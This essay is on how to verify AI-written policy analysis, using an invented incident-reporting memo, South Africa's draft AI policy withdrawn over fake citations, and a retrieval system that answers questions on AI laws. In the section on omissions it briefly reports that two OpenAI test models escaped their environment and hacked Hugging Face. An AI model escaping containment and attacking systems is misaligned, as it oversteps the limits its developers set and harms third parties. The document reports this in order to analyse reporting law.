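# Checking AI-produced AI governance and policy analysis

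## What there is to check in AI-written policy analysis

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, as well as the work of designing them. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, lists four kinds of research: working out which policies would reduce the largest risks, judging which of them are politically and technically achievable, studying technical subjects such as computing power and model testing, and forecasting how AI will develop. Lawyers and legislative staff turn some of this into draft rules, and advisers tell officials what has a chance of passing. Language models can now draft any of it within minutes or hours, and someone then has to decide how much to accept.

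AI-written analysis is attractive because it is fast and cheap. In *The 100x Research Institution*, a political scientist describes giving Claude, Anthropic's language model, a 2020 paper on voting by mail and asking it to replicate the findings and extend them with new election data. Claude finished in under an hour for about ten dollars, while the original paper took months. Graham Straus, a doctoral student who had not been involved in the project, then did the extension by hand and reviewed Claude's code line by line. Claude had coded the timing of the policy correctly for 29 of 30 California counties, and its data correlated above 0.999 with his. But it had also missed some races, did not run calculations it had the inputs for, and documented its work poorly.

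Straus needed several days to establish this. The essay values two days of a skilled student's time at about $1,040, roughly a hundred times what the AI cost, but that comparison leaves out the cost of the audit. An audit as thorough as Straus's costs more than doing the work by hand because it includes that work.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the same problem economically. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result can fall only so far, because verification takes human time and feedback is slow. Human capacity to verify therefore limits what AI labour is worth. They note that AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds.

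OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks from real occupations. On a subset of these tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates from these figures that if an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times faster, even if drafting takes no time. With GPT-5's drafting time, the limit is 3.56, and it falls to 1.12 if the expert redoes from scratch every draft that does not beat the expert's own work. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but a better one could not exceed the 3.7 limit without faster review.

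A few terms make it easier to compare pieces of work. A *check* is any procedure that would probably expose an error if there were one. Its *checking cost* is the expert time, money and delay it requires, and its *detection rate* is the share of errors it catches. A claim *resolves* when evidence that all sides accept shows whether it is right or wrong, and its *resolution time* is how long that takes.

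### A sample memo

The memo in this example is invented. A Senate staffer asks a language model to analyse a federal bill under which developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish incident reports. (An operation is one arithmetic step, and the total measures the size of a training run.) The idea has a real background: the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), made the case for incident reporting, with aviation among its precedents. The model returns four pages that include these claims:

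- **Existing law:** "California's SB 53 requires developers of models above this size to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days."
- **Cited study:** "Federal investigators found that hospitals failed to capture 49% of patient harm events."
- **Draft clause:** "A developer shall publish a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it."
- **Forecast:** "Unreported incidents will fall by 30% in three years."
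- **Feasibility:** "This could pass the Senate."

The costs in the table are rough guesses, meant only to show the spread.

| Claim | What would show it wrong | Who could tell | Checking cost | Resolution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | The text of the statute | Any careful reader | Minutes | None |
| Cited study | The study itself | Any careful reader, sometimes a specialist | Up to an hour or two | None |
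| Draft clause | A gap, a conflict with other law, an adverse ruling | Lawyers who know the field | Hours to days | Partly none, partly until a court rules |
| Forecast | Independent counts of incidents before and after | Investigators with access to company records | A large study | Three years at the very least |
| Feasibility | Hardly anything | People who know the senators, and they may disagree | A few conversations | Possibly never |

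The claim about California is true. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) confirms the threshold, the 15 days and the recipient, which is the state's Office of Emergency Services. A fuller memo would add that a developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the bill would change the secrecy of the reports, the memo would also explain that they are exempt from California's public records law, with anonymised yearly summaries due from 2027. The claim also needs a date because the state's law may soon change. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

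A reader checking the hospital study has to ask whether the source exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The existence check takes a minute and catches fabricated citations like those that led South Africa to withdraw its AI policy. The source here is real. It is *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS). The support check takes longer. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the investigators traced 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and that the same office had put the share missed at 86% in 2012. A memo citing the study would pass the existence check but fail the support check if it gave 86% as the latest figure or took the 49% to describe reports to government. The 49% is the share of harm events that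 hospitals failed to capture in their own systems. A companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, covers how few of the captured events reached regulators.

The draft clause looks finished, and a reader without legal training would probably accept it. A lawyer would notice that it does not define "critical safety incident" or name an enforcer or a penalty. It also has no exception for sensitive details, so a company might have to describe a security hole before fixing it. SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents for similar reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a 72-hour reporting deadline for New York and a tiered one for California. The clause does not specify whether a federal deadline would replace these or add to them. Legal review can find all these problems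 in hours or days, but no one will know how a judge would read the clause until a developer contests it.

Nobody can look up the number of unreported incidents. Someone has to find incidents by other means and then check which ones developers reported. The hospital investigators used a similar method, identifying harm events independently and then tracing them in the hospitals' systems. Those patients left hospital in October 2018, and the report appeared almost seven years later, in July 2025. On the same schedule, the three-year result of a law in force from January 2027 would arrive near the end of 2036.

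The forecast is also ambiguous, because the share of incidents that go unreported can fall while the number rises. Suppose developers have 100 incidents in the first year and leave 50 unreported, and three years later they have 200 and leave 60 unreported. The unreported share has dropped from 50% to 30%, but the number has gone up by a fifth. Even a real fall would not prove that the law caused it, because nobody observes what would have happened without the law. Hospitals went from missing 86% of harm events to missing 49%, and nobody can tell why from those two figures alone.

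The feasibility claim is confirmed if the Senate passes the bill, but if the Senate rejects it or never takes it up, the adviser can still reply that it could have passed with a better sponsor or in a calmer month. CSIS found that moderate state bills on advanced AI became law while the most demanding failed, and that legislators in both California and New York removed a requirement to use outside evaluators before their bills were signed, though Illinois kept one. The Trump administration has opposed state rules and wants a light national law that overrides them. From this evidence, one reader will see an opening for a modest disclosure bill, and another will expect the White House to resist any new requirement. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith groups "some forms of political debate" with philosophy, as subjects where people have little to rely on except their own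 thinking.

### When delegating pays

A simplified rule, meant as an illustration, shows how these quantities combine. Delegating a piece of work pays when

*review cost + expected loss from missed errors < cost of doing it oneself + expected loss from one's own errors.*

The expected loss from missed errors is the chance of a serious error, times the share of such errors that review misses, times the harm each missed error does.

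Suppose the memo would take an analyst 40 hours to write, and an AI's draft would take 10 hours to review. The draft has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and a missed error leads to a loss of 100 hours. If the reviewer catches 80% of serious errors, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 hours. If the reviewer catches 10%, it is 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 hours. Analysts make mistakes too, so assume the analyst's own memo has a 5% chance of going out with a serious error.

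| | Harm of 100 hours | Harm of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst writes the memo | 40 + 5 = 45 | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| AI writes, review catches 80% | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| AI writes, review catches 10% | 10 + 27 = 37 | 10 + 270 = 280 |

When errors do little harm, delegating is better than writing the memo even with a nearly useless review, because the hours saved on writing outweigh the extra mistakes. When the harm is ten times larger, delegating with the poor review takes three times as many total hours as writing the memo, counting the harm from errors as hours. Delegating with the good review still has the lowest total, but only because the analyst is assumed to have a 5% error rate. At 2%, writing the memo would total 60 hours, less than delegating with either review. Studies of time saved tend to overlook the harm from errors, and *GDPval* explicitly leaves catastrophic mistakes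 out of its speed and cost analysis. Such mistakes matter a great deal in policy work, since a bad clause can bind thousands of people for years.

Detection rates in real review can be low. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found about three errors or fewer. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. The papers reported medical trials, and errors in policy memos may be easier or harder to find. At a detection rate of 30%, the delegated memo comes to 31 hours when the harm is small and 220 when it is large.

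Longer review helps most when the reviewer is already good at finding errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. Detection rises with effort at a diminishing rate. One formula the paper uses for detection is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α is the worker's skill at finding errors. If this formula holds for the memo, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in ten hours would catch 96% in twenty, which would cut the total at the larger harm from 70 hours to 32. A reviewer who catches 10% in ten hours would catch 19% in twenty, and the total would fall only from 280 hours to 263.

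The model also counts the time spent redoing work after a reviewer finds an error. For the memo with good review, this adds up to about 10 hours and does not change which option is best. Two results are relevant to policy offices. First, the worker's best choice is generally to delegate everything or nothing, so a small difference in the ability to find errors can change the best choice from one to the other. Second, delegation can benefit the worker while harming the institution. A staffer who saves time by delegating and never faces the consequences of a bad clause has good reason to delegate too much.

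*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts first grade an AI's output on pilot tasks. The organisation then uses those grades, rather than a guess, to set a threshold for releasing answers without further human review. Tasks on which the AI falls below the threshold go to a person. This should suit legal summaries and citations, but an expert who grades a forecast for 2030 can only offer another opinion.

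### False statements, omissions and bad judgment

The rule treats all serious errors alike, but reviewers catch some kinds more easily than others, and false statements are the easiest to catch. If the memo had said that SB 53 makes developers *publish* their incident reports, anyone who opened the statute would have seen the mistake.

Looking up each sentence in an analysis won't reveal what it omits. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this triggered California's law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, and OpenAI itself disclosed the event. The state held that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the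 first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold is high. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

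The sample memo describes SB 53 accurately but does not mention the hack. A reviewer who compared every sentence with its source would find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know the field already or repeat some of the research, as Straus did when he collected the voting data himself.

A memo can pass that check and still show bad judgment. Suppose it did mention the hack and still recommended the bill as drafted. If the bill borrowed California's definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had no duty to publish anything in July, so the staffer might do better to work on the definition. OpenAI took that position in August, when it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. But a broader definition also means more reports for officials to sort, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) counts the triage of incident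 information among the design choices California still has to make. People who agree on every fact in the memo could disagree about whether to broaden the definition. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to score AI policy proposals against explicit rubrics, which deliberately exclude whether a policy is effective or desirable. 80,000 Hours warns that even after a policy is enacted, it is usually hard to know whether it was good or bad overall.

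## South Africa's withdrawn AI policy: checking citations

The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April 2026. Cabinet had approved it on 25 March, and the public had until 10 June to comment. The 86-page draft proposed seven new bodies, including a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an insurance "superfund" for people harmed by AI systems. It ends with a numbered list of 67 references.

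Two weeks later, journalists at the news site News24 checked that list. They looked for each journal, then for the article in the issue cited, and wrote to editors when they could not find it. News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) gives five examples. One is an article on legal frameworks for AI, supposedly by Burman and Sewpersadh in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal's managing editor replied that it had not published the article or anything by anyone named Burman. Another reference cites an *AI Policy Journal* that does not seem to exist. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, searched for three of the references, first himself and then with an AI tool, and found none.

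The department first said the draft had "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. But the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on Sunday 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility. He said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

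A month later, the department appeared before a parliamentary committee. Its director-general said staff had used ChatGPT to edit the document, according to the technology news site ITWeb. Malatsi admitted that nobody in his office had checked the references one by one, and that the department had no system for catching undisclosed use of AI. The department had suspended two officials while it investigated, and some committee members worried that the two were scapegoats.

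Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, and a Gazette notice formalised it on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). An unpaid panel of outside experts is advising on a new version. The department first planned to submit the new version to Cabinet by November 2026 and open it for comment in January 2027. By late October, the Cabinet date had slipped to March 2027, with public comment to follow, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). Officials rewriting the policy have since told the committee that they had no mandate to brief it, while the committee weighed a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, according to the latest report, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (24 November 2026). If the current schedule holds, public comment on the new draft will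 open about a year after the old one was released.

### How many references were fake

The best-supported count of fictitious references is at least six of 67. It comes from News24, which checked the references and said it could not establish the exact number. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the fictitious share of references to academic sources as "at least 10%". The two figures have different denominators, so this one can be higher than News24's six of 67, or 9%, without contradicting it.

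Of the 67 entries, 28 are letters rather than academic sources. Companies, universities and individuals sent them to the department during an earlier consultation. Assuming that all six fakes are among the other 39 entries, at least 15% of those are fake. Only 16 entries name a journal, and five of them (31%) are the fakes that News24 identified by title. DLA Piper's figure is therefore true, but it understates the problem for someone who relied on the draft's academic literature.

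### Four levels of checking

Besides checking that a source exists and supports the claim it is cited for, a reviewer can compare the reference's details with the published record and look at other research to see whether the source represents it fairly. The costs below are rough guesses.

| Level | What the reviewer does | Cost | How much software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks up the title in a catalogue, then in the journal's own contents | A minute or two if the source is real, perhaps 15 if it is fake | Nearly all, for published work |
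| Details | Compares authors, title, year, edition and pages with the record | A minute or two | Nearly all |
| Support | Reads the relevant part of the source next to the sentence | 15 minutes to an hour | A first pass, if it can get the full text |
| Fair representation | Searches for other studies and weighs them | Hours to days for each important claim | The search, but little of the weighing |

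Checking whether a reference exists takes longer when it is fake, because it is harder to establish that something does not exist. Stellenbosch University (2026) warns that made-up references are difficult to spot because they are often correctly formatted. News24 had to wait for editors to answer. Software can query a registry of published articles in seconds, but it would also have failed to find the 28 consultation submissions on this list, which are in the department's own files, so someone would still have had to separate them from the missing articles.

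The draft also gets details wrong about real sources. It lists a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville under "Goodfellow, I., Yoshua, B., & Aaron, C.", treating two first names as surnames. It dates the third edition of another textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, to 2021, the year of the fourth edition. For the "Futures Triangle", the planning method behind the whole policy, a footnote cites a 2008 article by Sohail Inayatullah, but the reference list has a 2023 article by him with a different title in a different journal. People make such mistakes too, and most do no harm, but in the Inayatullah case a reader cannot tell which article the drafters used, if they used either.

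Some coverage of the scandal also contains mistakes. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* says that the journals were real and only the articles were fake, although News24 could find no trace of the *AI Policy Journal*. It also says the policy has five pillars, but the draft has six. Someone citing this article could repeat both mistakes, and checking that the article exists would not catch them.

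A support check on the draft would have raised other questions. The draft cites a paper on classifying ultrasound images of the heart to explain what supervised and unsupervised learning are. For a sentence about machine learning bringing "transformative advancements across industries", it cites a paper by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo on how automation displaces workers and what can offset this. Both sources exist, so an automated lookup would have passed them.

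The draft's biggest number has no citation, so even a reviewer who checked every citation would have missed it. The department wrote that AI should add about $19.9 trillion to the global economy by 2030. Tracing this forecast to its source would not be enough, because other economists expect far less. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. The two figures measure different things, and his may well prove too pessimistic. But a fair summary of the evidence for ministers would have included the wide range of estimates, and only a reviewer who knows the literature would notice that the draft left it out.

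### What a sample would have caught

A busy official might check only some of the references. Suppose that exactly six of the 67 are fake and the official picks ten at random. The chance that a particular fake is among the 57 unchecked entries is 57/67. Given that, the chance that the next one is also unchecked is 56/66, and so on for all six:

(57/67) × (56/66) × (55/65) × (54/64) × (53/63) × (52/62) ≈ 0.36

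So the official finds at least one fake about 64% of the time. The table gives this probability for other sample sizes and for a list with a single fake. These figures are correct only if the official recognises any fake they look up.

| References checked | Finds at least one of six fakes | Finds a single fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 7% |
| 10 | 64% | 15% |
| 20 | 89% | 30% |
| 30 | 98% | 45% |
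| 67 | 100% | 100% |

Finding one fake citation is enough to stop publication and trigger a full check, so checking a sample of 20 would probably have kept the department from publishing the fakes. A sample that size is much less likely to catch a fake when the list contains only one or two.

Choosing which references to check helps more than checking more of them. Invented references usually imitate journal articles, and an official who knew this could have checked five entries at random from the 16 that name a journal. With five fakes among the 16, this gives an 89% chance of catching at least one, the same as checking 20 random entries from the whole list.

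There was little reason to check only a sample, however, because checking the whole list takes about three and a half hours, allowing 15 minutes for each fake reference and two minutes for each of the 61 others. By the rule for when delegating is worthwhile, this is a very good use of time, since the harm it would have prevented includes a year's delay. The department, Cabinet and the Gazette all handled the document before publication, and any of them could have made time for the check.

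Sampling makes more sense for support checks. Reading 39 sources at half an hour each would take about 20 hours, so a reviewer might check the claims that matter most to the recommendations and add a few at random. If a fifth of the citations did not support their sentences, ten random checks would find at least one problem 89% of the time. If the drafters also put a page number and a quoted passage next to each citation, a reviewer could do many support checks in a few minutes each. After the withdrawal, the Academy of Science of South Africa, ASSAf (2026), similarly called for traceable evidence and for documentation of the sources and methods behind a policy.

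### How often AI-written citations hold up

The Next Web reports several measurements of citation errors, each counting something different. It says a study in *Nature* found that 2.6% of academic papers from 2025 had at least one citation that an AI may have invented, up from 0.3% in 2024. The detection company GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found over 100 hallucinated citations in at least 53 of them, or about 1.3% of the papers. A third study tested several models on writing bibliographic references and found that only 26.5% of the references were entirely correct.

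These numbers are compatible. People wrote most of the conference papers, and a paper was counted if it had even one bad citation. If a NeurIPS paper has about 40 references, GPTZero found problems in well under 0.1% of all references, compared with 9% in the South African list. The 26.5% is a share of references taken directly from a model. It combines the existence and details levels, so the remaining 73.5% includes both invented sources and real ones with a wrong year or page.

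The *Nature* rate and the total extrapolated from it both need a support check against the original before anyone puts them in a memo. The Next Web adds that if the 2.6% rate holds across some seven million publications, more than 110,000 papers contain invalid references. But 2.6% of seven million is 182,000. The lower total would fit a rate of about 1.6%, so the article may have merged two estimates.

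None of these figures covers research agents, the systems that search the web, read what they find and write a report with links. Agents should be less likely to invent a source because they can cite a page they have just opened, but they can still misreport what it says. *ReportBench* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, tested for such errors by asking agents to write literature reviews on the subjects of published survey papers. Software extracted each cited statement and retrieved its source, and a language model judged whether the source supported the statement. About 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI's Deep Research and 73% of those from Google's Gemini agent matched their sources.

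Those agents are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better. The judge was also a language model, so some of the failures may be its own mistakes. Still, the result suggests that reviewers of agent-written work should spend time checking cited statements against their sources, because perhaps one in five or ten needs correcting even where every link works. As a crude test of fair representation, *ReportBench* also compared the agents' sources with the bibliographies of the human surveys. The agents found only a few percent of the works those surveys cited. A short report has no room for hundreds of sources, so this is weak evidence of whether the agents chose well, and a person who knows the subject would have to judge that.

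Even an AI with high accuracy per citation will also often produce a list with an error in it. If it gets 99% of its references right and its errors are independent, a list of 67 has a 49% chance of containing at least one bad reference. An office that publishes a policy with a list that long every month would have about six flawed lists a year. As long as one fake reference can discredit a document, somebody has to check that every reference exists, even when the tools are very good.

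### What a clean reference list proves

Several people who knew the field thought South Africa's draft was decent policy despite its bad citations. In Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, two of the firm's lawyers expected the policy's basic direction to survive because the government's 2024 framework, on which the department had built the draft, is still in place. In *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment*, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, which runs an index of countries' AI policies, called much of the draft "very good" and praised its attention to rights and inequality. Dirk Brand, who has published research on responsible AI in government, found the substance "quite balanced", according to Currency's *SA’s AI policy needs a reboot* (2026). When asked, he said the drafters could well have written the policy first and then had an AI supply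 academic support for it.

The document fits his guess. Its first 40 pages have 24 footnotes, and none cites the five fakes that News24 named. The section that proposes the new institutions has no footnotes. An article in the *AI Policy Journal* probably did not persuade the department that South Africa needs an AI ombudsperson. If he is right, deleting the fakes would not have changed the strength of the case for the policy. But the same would be true if the AI had supplied real articles, since the drafters would not have learned anything from those either.

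Fake citations can do more damage when a document's conclusions depend on them. The consulting firm Deloitte refunded money to the Australian government over an AI-assisted report with fabricated citations, a case that TechCentral recalled in its coverage of the South African row. In November 2025 a local news outlet, The Independent, found at least four citations of nonexistent papers in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, for about C$1.6 million. One was a study of whether a scheme to retain rural nurses was cost-effective. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations. That defence is harder to accept in the Canadian case than in South Africa, because nobody can work out from general principles whether a retention scheme is worth its cost. The province needs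 a real study or has to treat the claim as unproven.

Fourie, by contrast, told News24 that the error would now make people doubt the credibility of the whole document. This is a reasonable inference even if no conclusion relied on the fake citations, because they showed that nobody had looked up those sources before publication. Readers therefore have less reason to trust that anyone checked the legal descriptions or the budget assumptions. Malatsi's decision to withdraw the entire draft instead of correcting six lines makes more sense on Fourie's view than on Fasken's.

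A clean reference list is weaker evidence of a careful team than a fake reference is of a careless one, and it gets weaker as AI tools improve. In an invented case, half of all drafts come from careful teams, whose reference lists are always clean, and half come from careless teams. If 80% of the careless drafts contain a fake reference, a clean list means an 83% chance that the team was careful. If AI tools then start looking up every reference automatically, so that only 10% of the careless drafts contain a fake, a clean list means only a 53% chance, barely above the 50% chance before anyone checks the list.

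The strongest criticisms of South Africa's draft concerned its content rather than its references. Brand thought it created too many institutions and neglected the overlap with the existing privacy regulator. The technology investor Stafford Masie objected that it set up governance bodies before the state had committed substantial funding to computing power or energy. The department wanted to model the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, a state scheme for crash victims, and DLA Piper asked who would pay for it and how compensation would be calculated. The timetable also contained a mistake that a reader could find without looking anything up. The draft scheduled the policy's completion for the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before publication.

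*Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the expert panel is to assess whether the policy positions are sound and the evidence adequate, and to recommend "verified, published sources to replace fictitious citations". If the panel reads the research before deciding which positions to keep, the new references will be evidence for those positions. But if it instead looks for real articles to attach to the old sentences, it will repeat by hand what Brand suspects the drafters did with an AI, and checking that the sources exist will not reveal the problem.

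## A question-answering system for AI laws: checking factual claims

Claims about what existing laws require should be among the easiest to check, because the text of the law settles most of them. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (March 2026), Mathur, Rittner and colleagues at Purdue University tested how often an AI system gets such claims right. They built a system that answers questions using the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), which held 947 laws, regulations, standards and other policy documents about AI, more than half of them from the US Congress.

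### How the system works

The system uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program looks up relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them instead of relying on memory alone. It has four steps:

1. AGORA's researchers split the documents into 7,893 segments, averaging 226 words each.
2. A small model called ColBERT, the *retriever*, turns each word of each segment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.
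3. When a question comes in, the retriever does the same to the question and ranks the segments by how well they match.
4. The 20 best segments go, with the question, to Mistral-7B, a small open language model, which writes the answer.

For each word in the question, the retriever finds the most similar word in a segment, and the segment's score is the sum of these similarities:

S(q, p) = Σ_t max_s sim(u_t, v_s)

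Here u_t is the t-th word of the question q and v_s is the s-th word of the segment p.

The team then trained both parts on policy material. They marked segments as relevant or irrelevant to 127 questions and trained the retriever to score the relevant ones higher. People also chose the better of two answers to each of 2,000 questions, and the team trained the writing model to be more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones.

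The team built the test's 300 questions from factual statements in AI policy articles published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Some of the experts who wrote the articles helped.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.581 |
| Untuned retriever, untuned writer | 0.605 |
| Tuned retriever, untuned writer | 0.580 |
| Untuned retriever, tuned writer | 0.601 |
| Both tuned | 0.559 |
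| GPT-5.4 without web search | 0.777 |

Access to the laws raised the small model's accuracy by 2.4 points, or about seven questions in 300, which could easily be chance. With both parts tuned, the system did worse than the small model with no documents. Mathur and colleagues call the 0.601 version their best, although their table gives 0.605 for the untuned one. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, beat every version without using any documents. The questions came from public articles, so some of the answers may have been in its training data.

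### Why better retrieval did not help

Tuning did improve the top of the retriever's ranking. In a separate test with 50 questions, the untuned retriever put 22% of the relevant segments in its top five, and the best tuned version put 30% there. But the writing model receives 20 segments, and in the top 20 the share fell from 59% to about 50%. The tuned retriever may therefore have given the writing model fewer relevant segments. The comparison somewhat favours the untuned version, because the researchers drew the candidates for relevant segments from that version's results.

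A model may not use the right passage even when it is given that passage. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested language models on US state laws about unemployment benefits. The retriever put the right passage in its top five results 93% of the time, but the models cited the right one only 73% of the time.

AGORA also lacked some of the policies in the 300 questions. When a policy is missing, a better retriever will return a closer lookalike, such as last year's version of the same law. That looks like good evidence, whereas an obviously irrelevant passage might have been a sign to the writing model that something was wrong. Mathur and colleagues found that better retrieval sometimes led to more confident false answers in this situation. They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how often this happened.

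The obvious remedy is to have the system decline to answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a World Bank research assistant that replies "I don't know", with a reason, when its library of reports does not support an answer. But common test scores can penalise this. In *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026) asked their own system to compare the AI strategies of Egypt and India. The system replied that it could not make a full comparison because its sources lacked specific information about India's strategy, and then described Egypt's. This answer scored 0 out of 1 for relevance, although a policy analyst would much rather have it than an invented account of India's strategy.

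### Which errors a reader would notice

Readers who open the source can easily tell that it is outdated if the date is on the page. For example, one question was which section of the defence authorisation act for 2026 creates AI research institutes. AGORA did not yet have that act, so the retriever returned earlier years' versions, and the untuned writer sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law.

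It is harder to notice that a law has changed since someone saved the copy. The EU amended its AI Act through the "AI Omnibus", which took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new deadlines. A reader who checks an answer against the 2024 text could confirm a deadline that no longer applies. To catch this, the reader has to look for amendments as well as compare the answer with its source.

A passage from the wrong jurisdiction is also obvious to anyone who opens it. When asked how South Korea expects its public sector to speed up AI adoption, the system retrieved documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia and wrote about them as if they were Korean. Someone who read only the answer would probably miss the error, because governments borrow each other's language and the policies would sound plausible for Korea.

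In another case, the system retrieved a West Virginia bill for a question about Virginia. The scoring formula helps explain this error, because it counts "Virginia" in the bill as a match and doesn't deduct points for "West".

The formula also handles exclusions badly. When asked about pilot programmes run by organisations "other than" major governmental bodies, the system returned three segments from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. When asked about two named bills, one of them from Arizona, it returned a Utah bill first. A reader would quickly see that these sources were irrelevant. But if the system had found one of the two bills and only a marginal clause of the other, the comparison would have been badly lopsided, and only a reader who knew both bills would have noticed.

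The team also asked a researcher who knows Turkish and EU policy to review three answers. One compared how Turkey and the EU treat levels of risk. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others it classes as high-risk, with lighter rules or none for the rest. The answer began with the claim that Turkey's national AI strategy also sorts systems by risk, but a later sentence stated that the strategy does not explicitly mention this. A careful reader could spot the contradiction without checking the sources. Without the later sentence, the reader would have had to read the whole strategy to confirm that it has no risk tiers.

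The reviewer liked the second answer, which compared Turkey's strategy with other countries' AI laws, but thought it missed the main point, which is that the strategy does not mention any harms from AI. Looking up each sentence would not have revealed that the answer left this out, just as it would not have revealed the hack missing from the sample memo.

### One clause or thirty jurisdictions

To check what one clause requires, a reader opens the law, reads the clause and any definitions it uses, and makes sure the text is current, which might take ten minutes. If an AI produces a table of which of thirty jurisdictions require developers to report AI incidents, with 12 marked "yes" and 18 marked "no", each "yes" comes with a citation, so checking all 12 takes about two hours. A "no" has no clause to look up, so the reader has to search the jurisdiction's AI law and any other law that might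 contain such a duty, perhaps in a foreign language. At three hours each, checking the 18 "no" answers takes 54 hours.

More generally, the time it takes to find false statements depends on the length of the answer, but to find omissions, a checker has to search everything the answer could have covered. Reading the about 1.8 million words in AGORA's segments at 250 words a minute would take about 120 hours, and it still would not reveal laws that are missing from the archive.

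Even specialists with months to work miss things. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling the unemployment insurance rules of all fifty states. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, turned this compilation into 1,647 yes-or-no questions and tested AI research tools on them. One of the tools, STARA, came from a Stanford team that included some of the same researchers. STARA reported 181 provisions that were not in the official compilation. Each came with a citation, so the researchers could check them all, and 135 were real. Counting these as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

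STARA also missed 69 provisions that the lawyers had found. The tool gave no citations to follow for these, and the researchers knew about them only because the lawyers had already done the work by hand. A policy office that uses such a tool to avoid that work would have nothing to compare the tool's results with.

Checking only the provisions that a tool reports can favour a tool that misses most of the law. When checked against the lawyers' compilation, 69% of the provisions reported by Lexis+ AI, a commercial product, were correct, compared with 50% for its rival Westlaw AI. But Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the compilation, while Westlaw AI found 91%.

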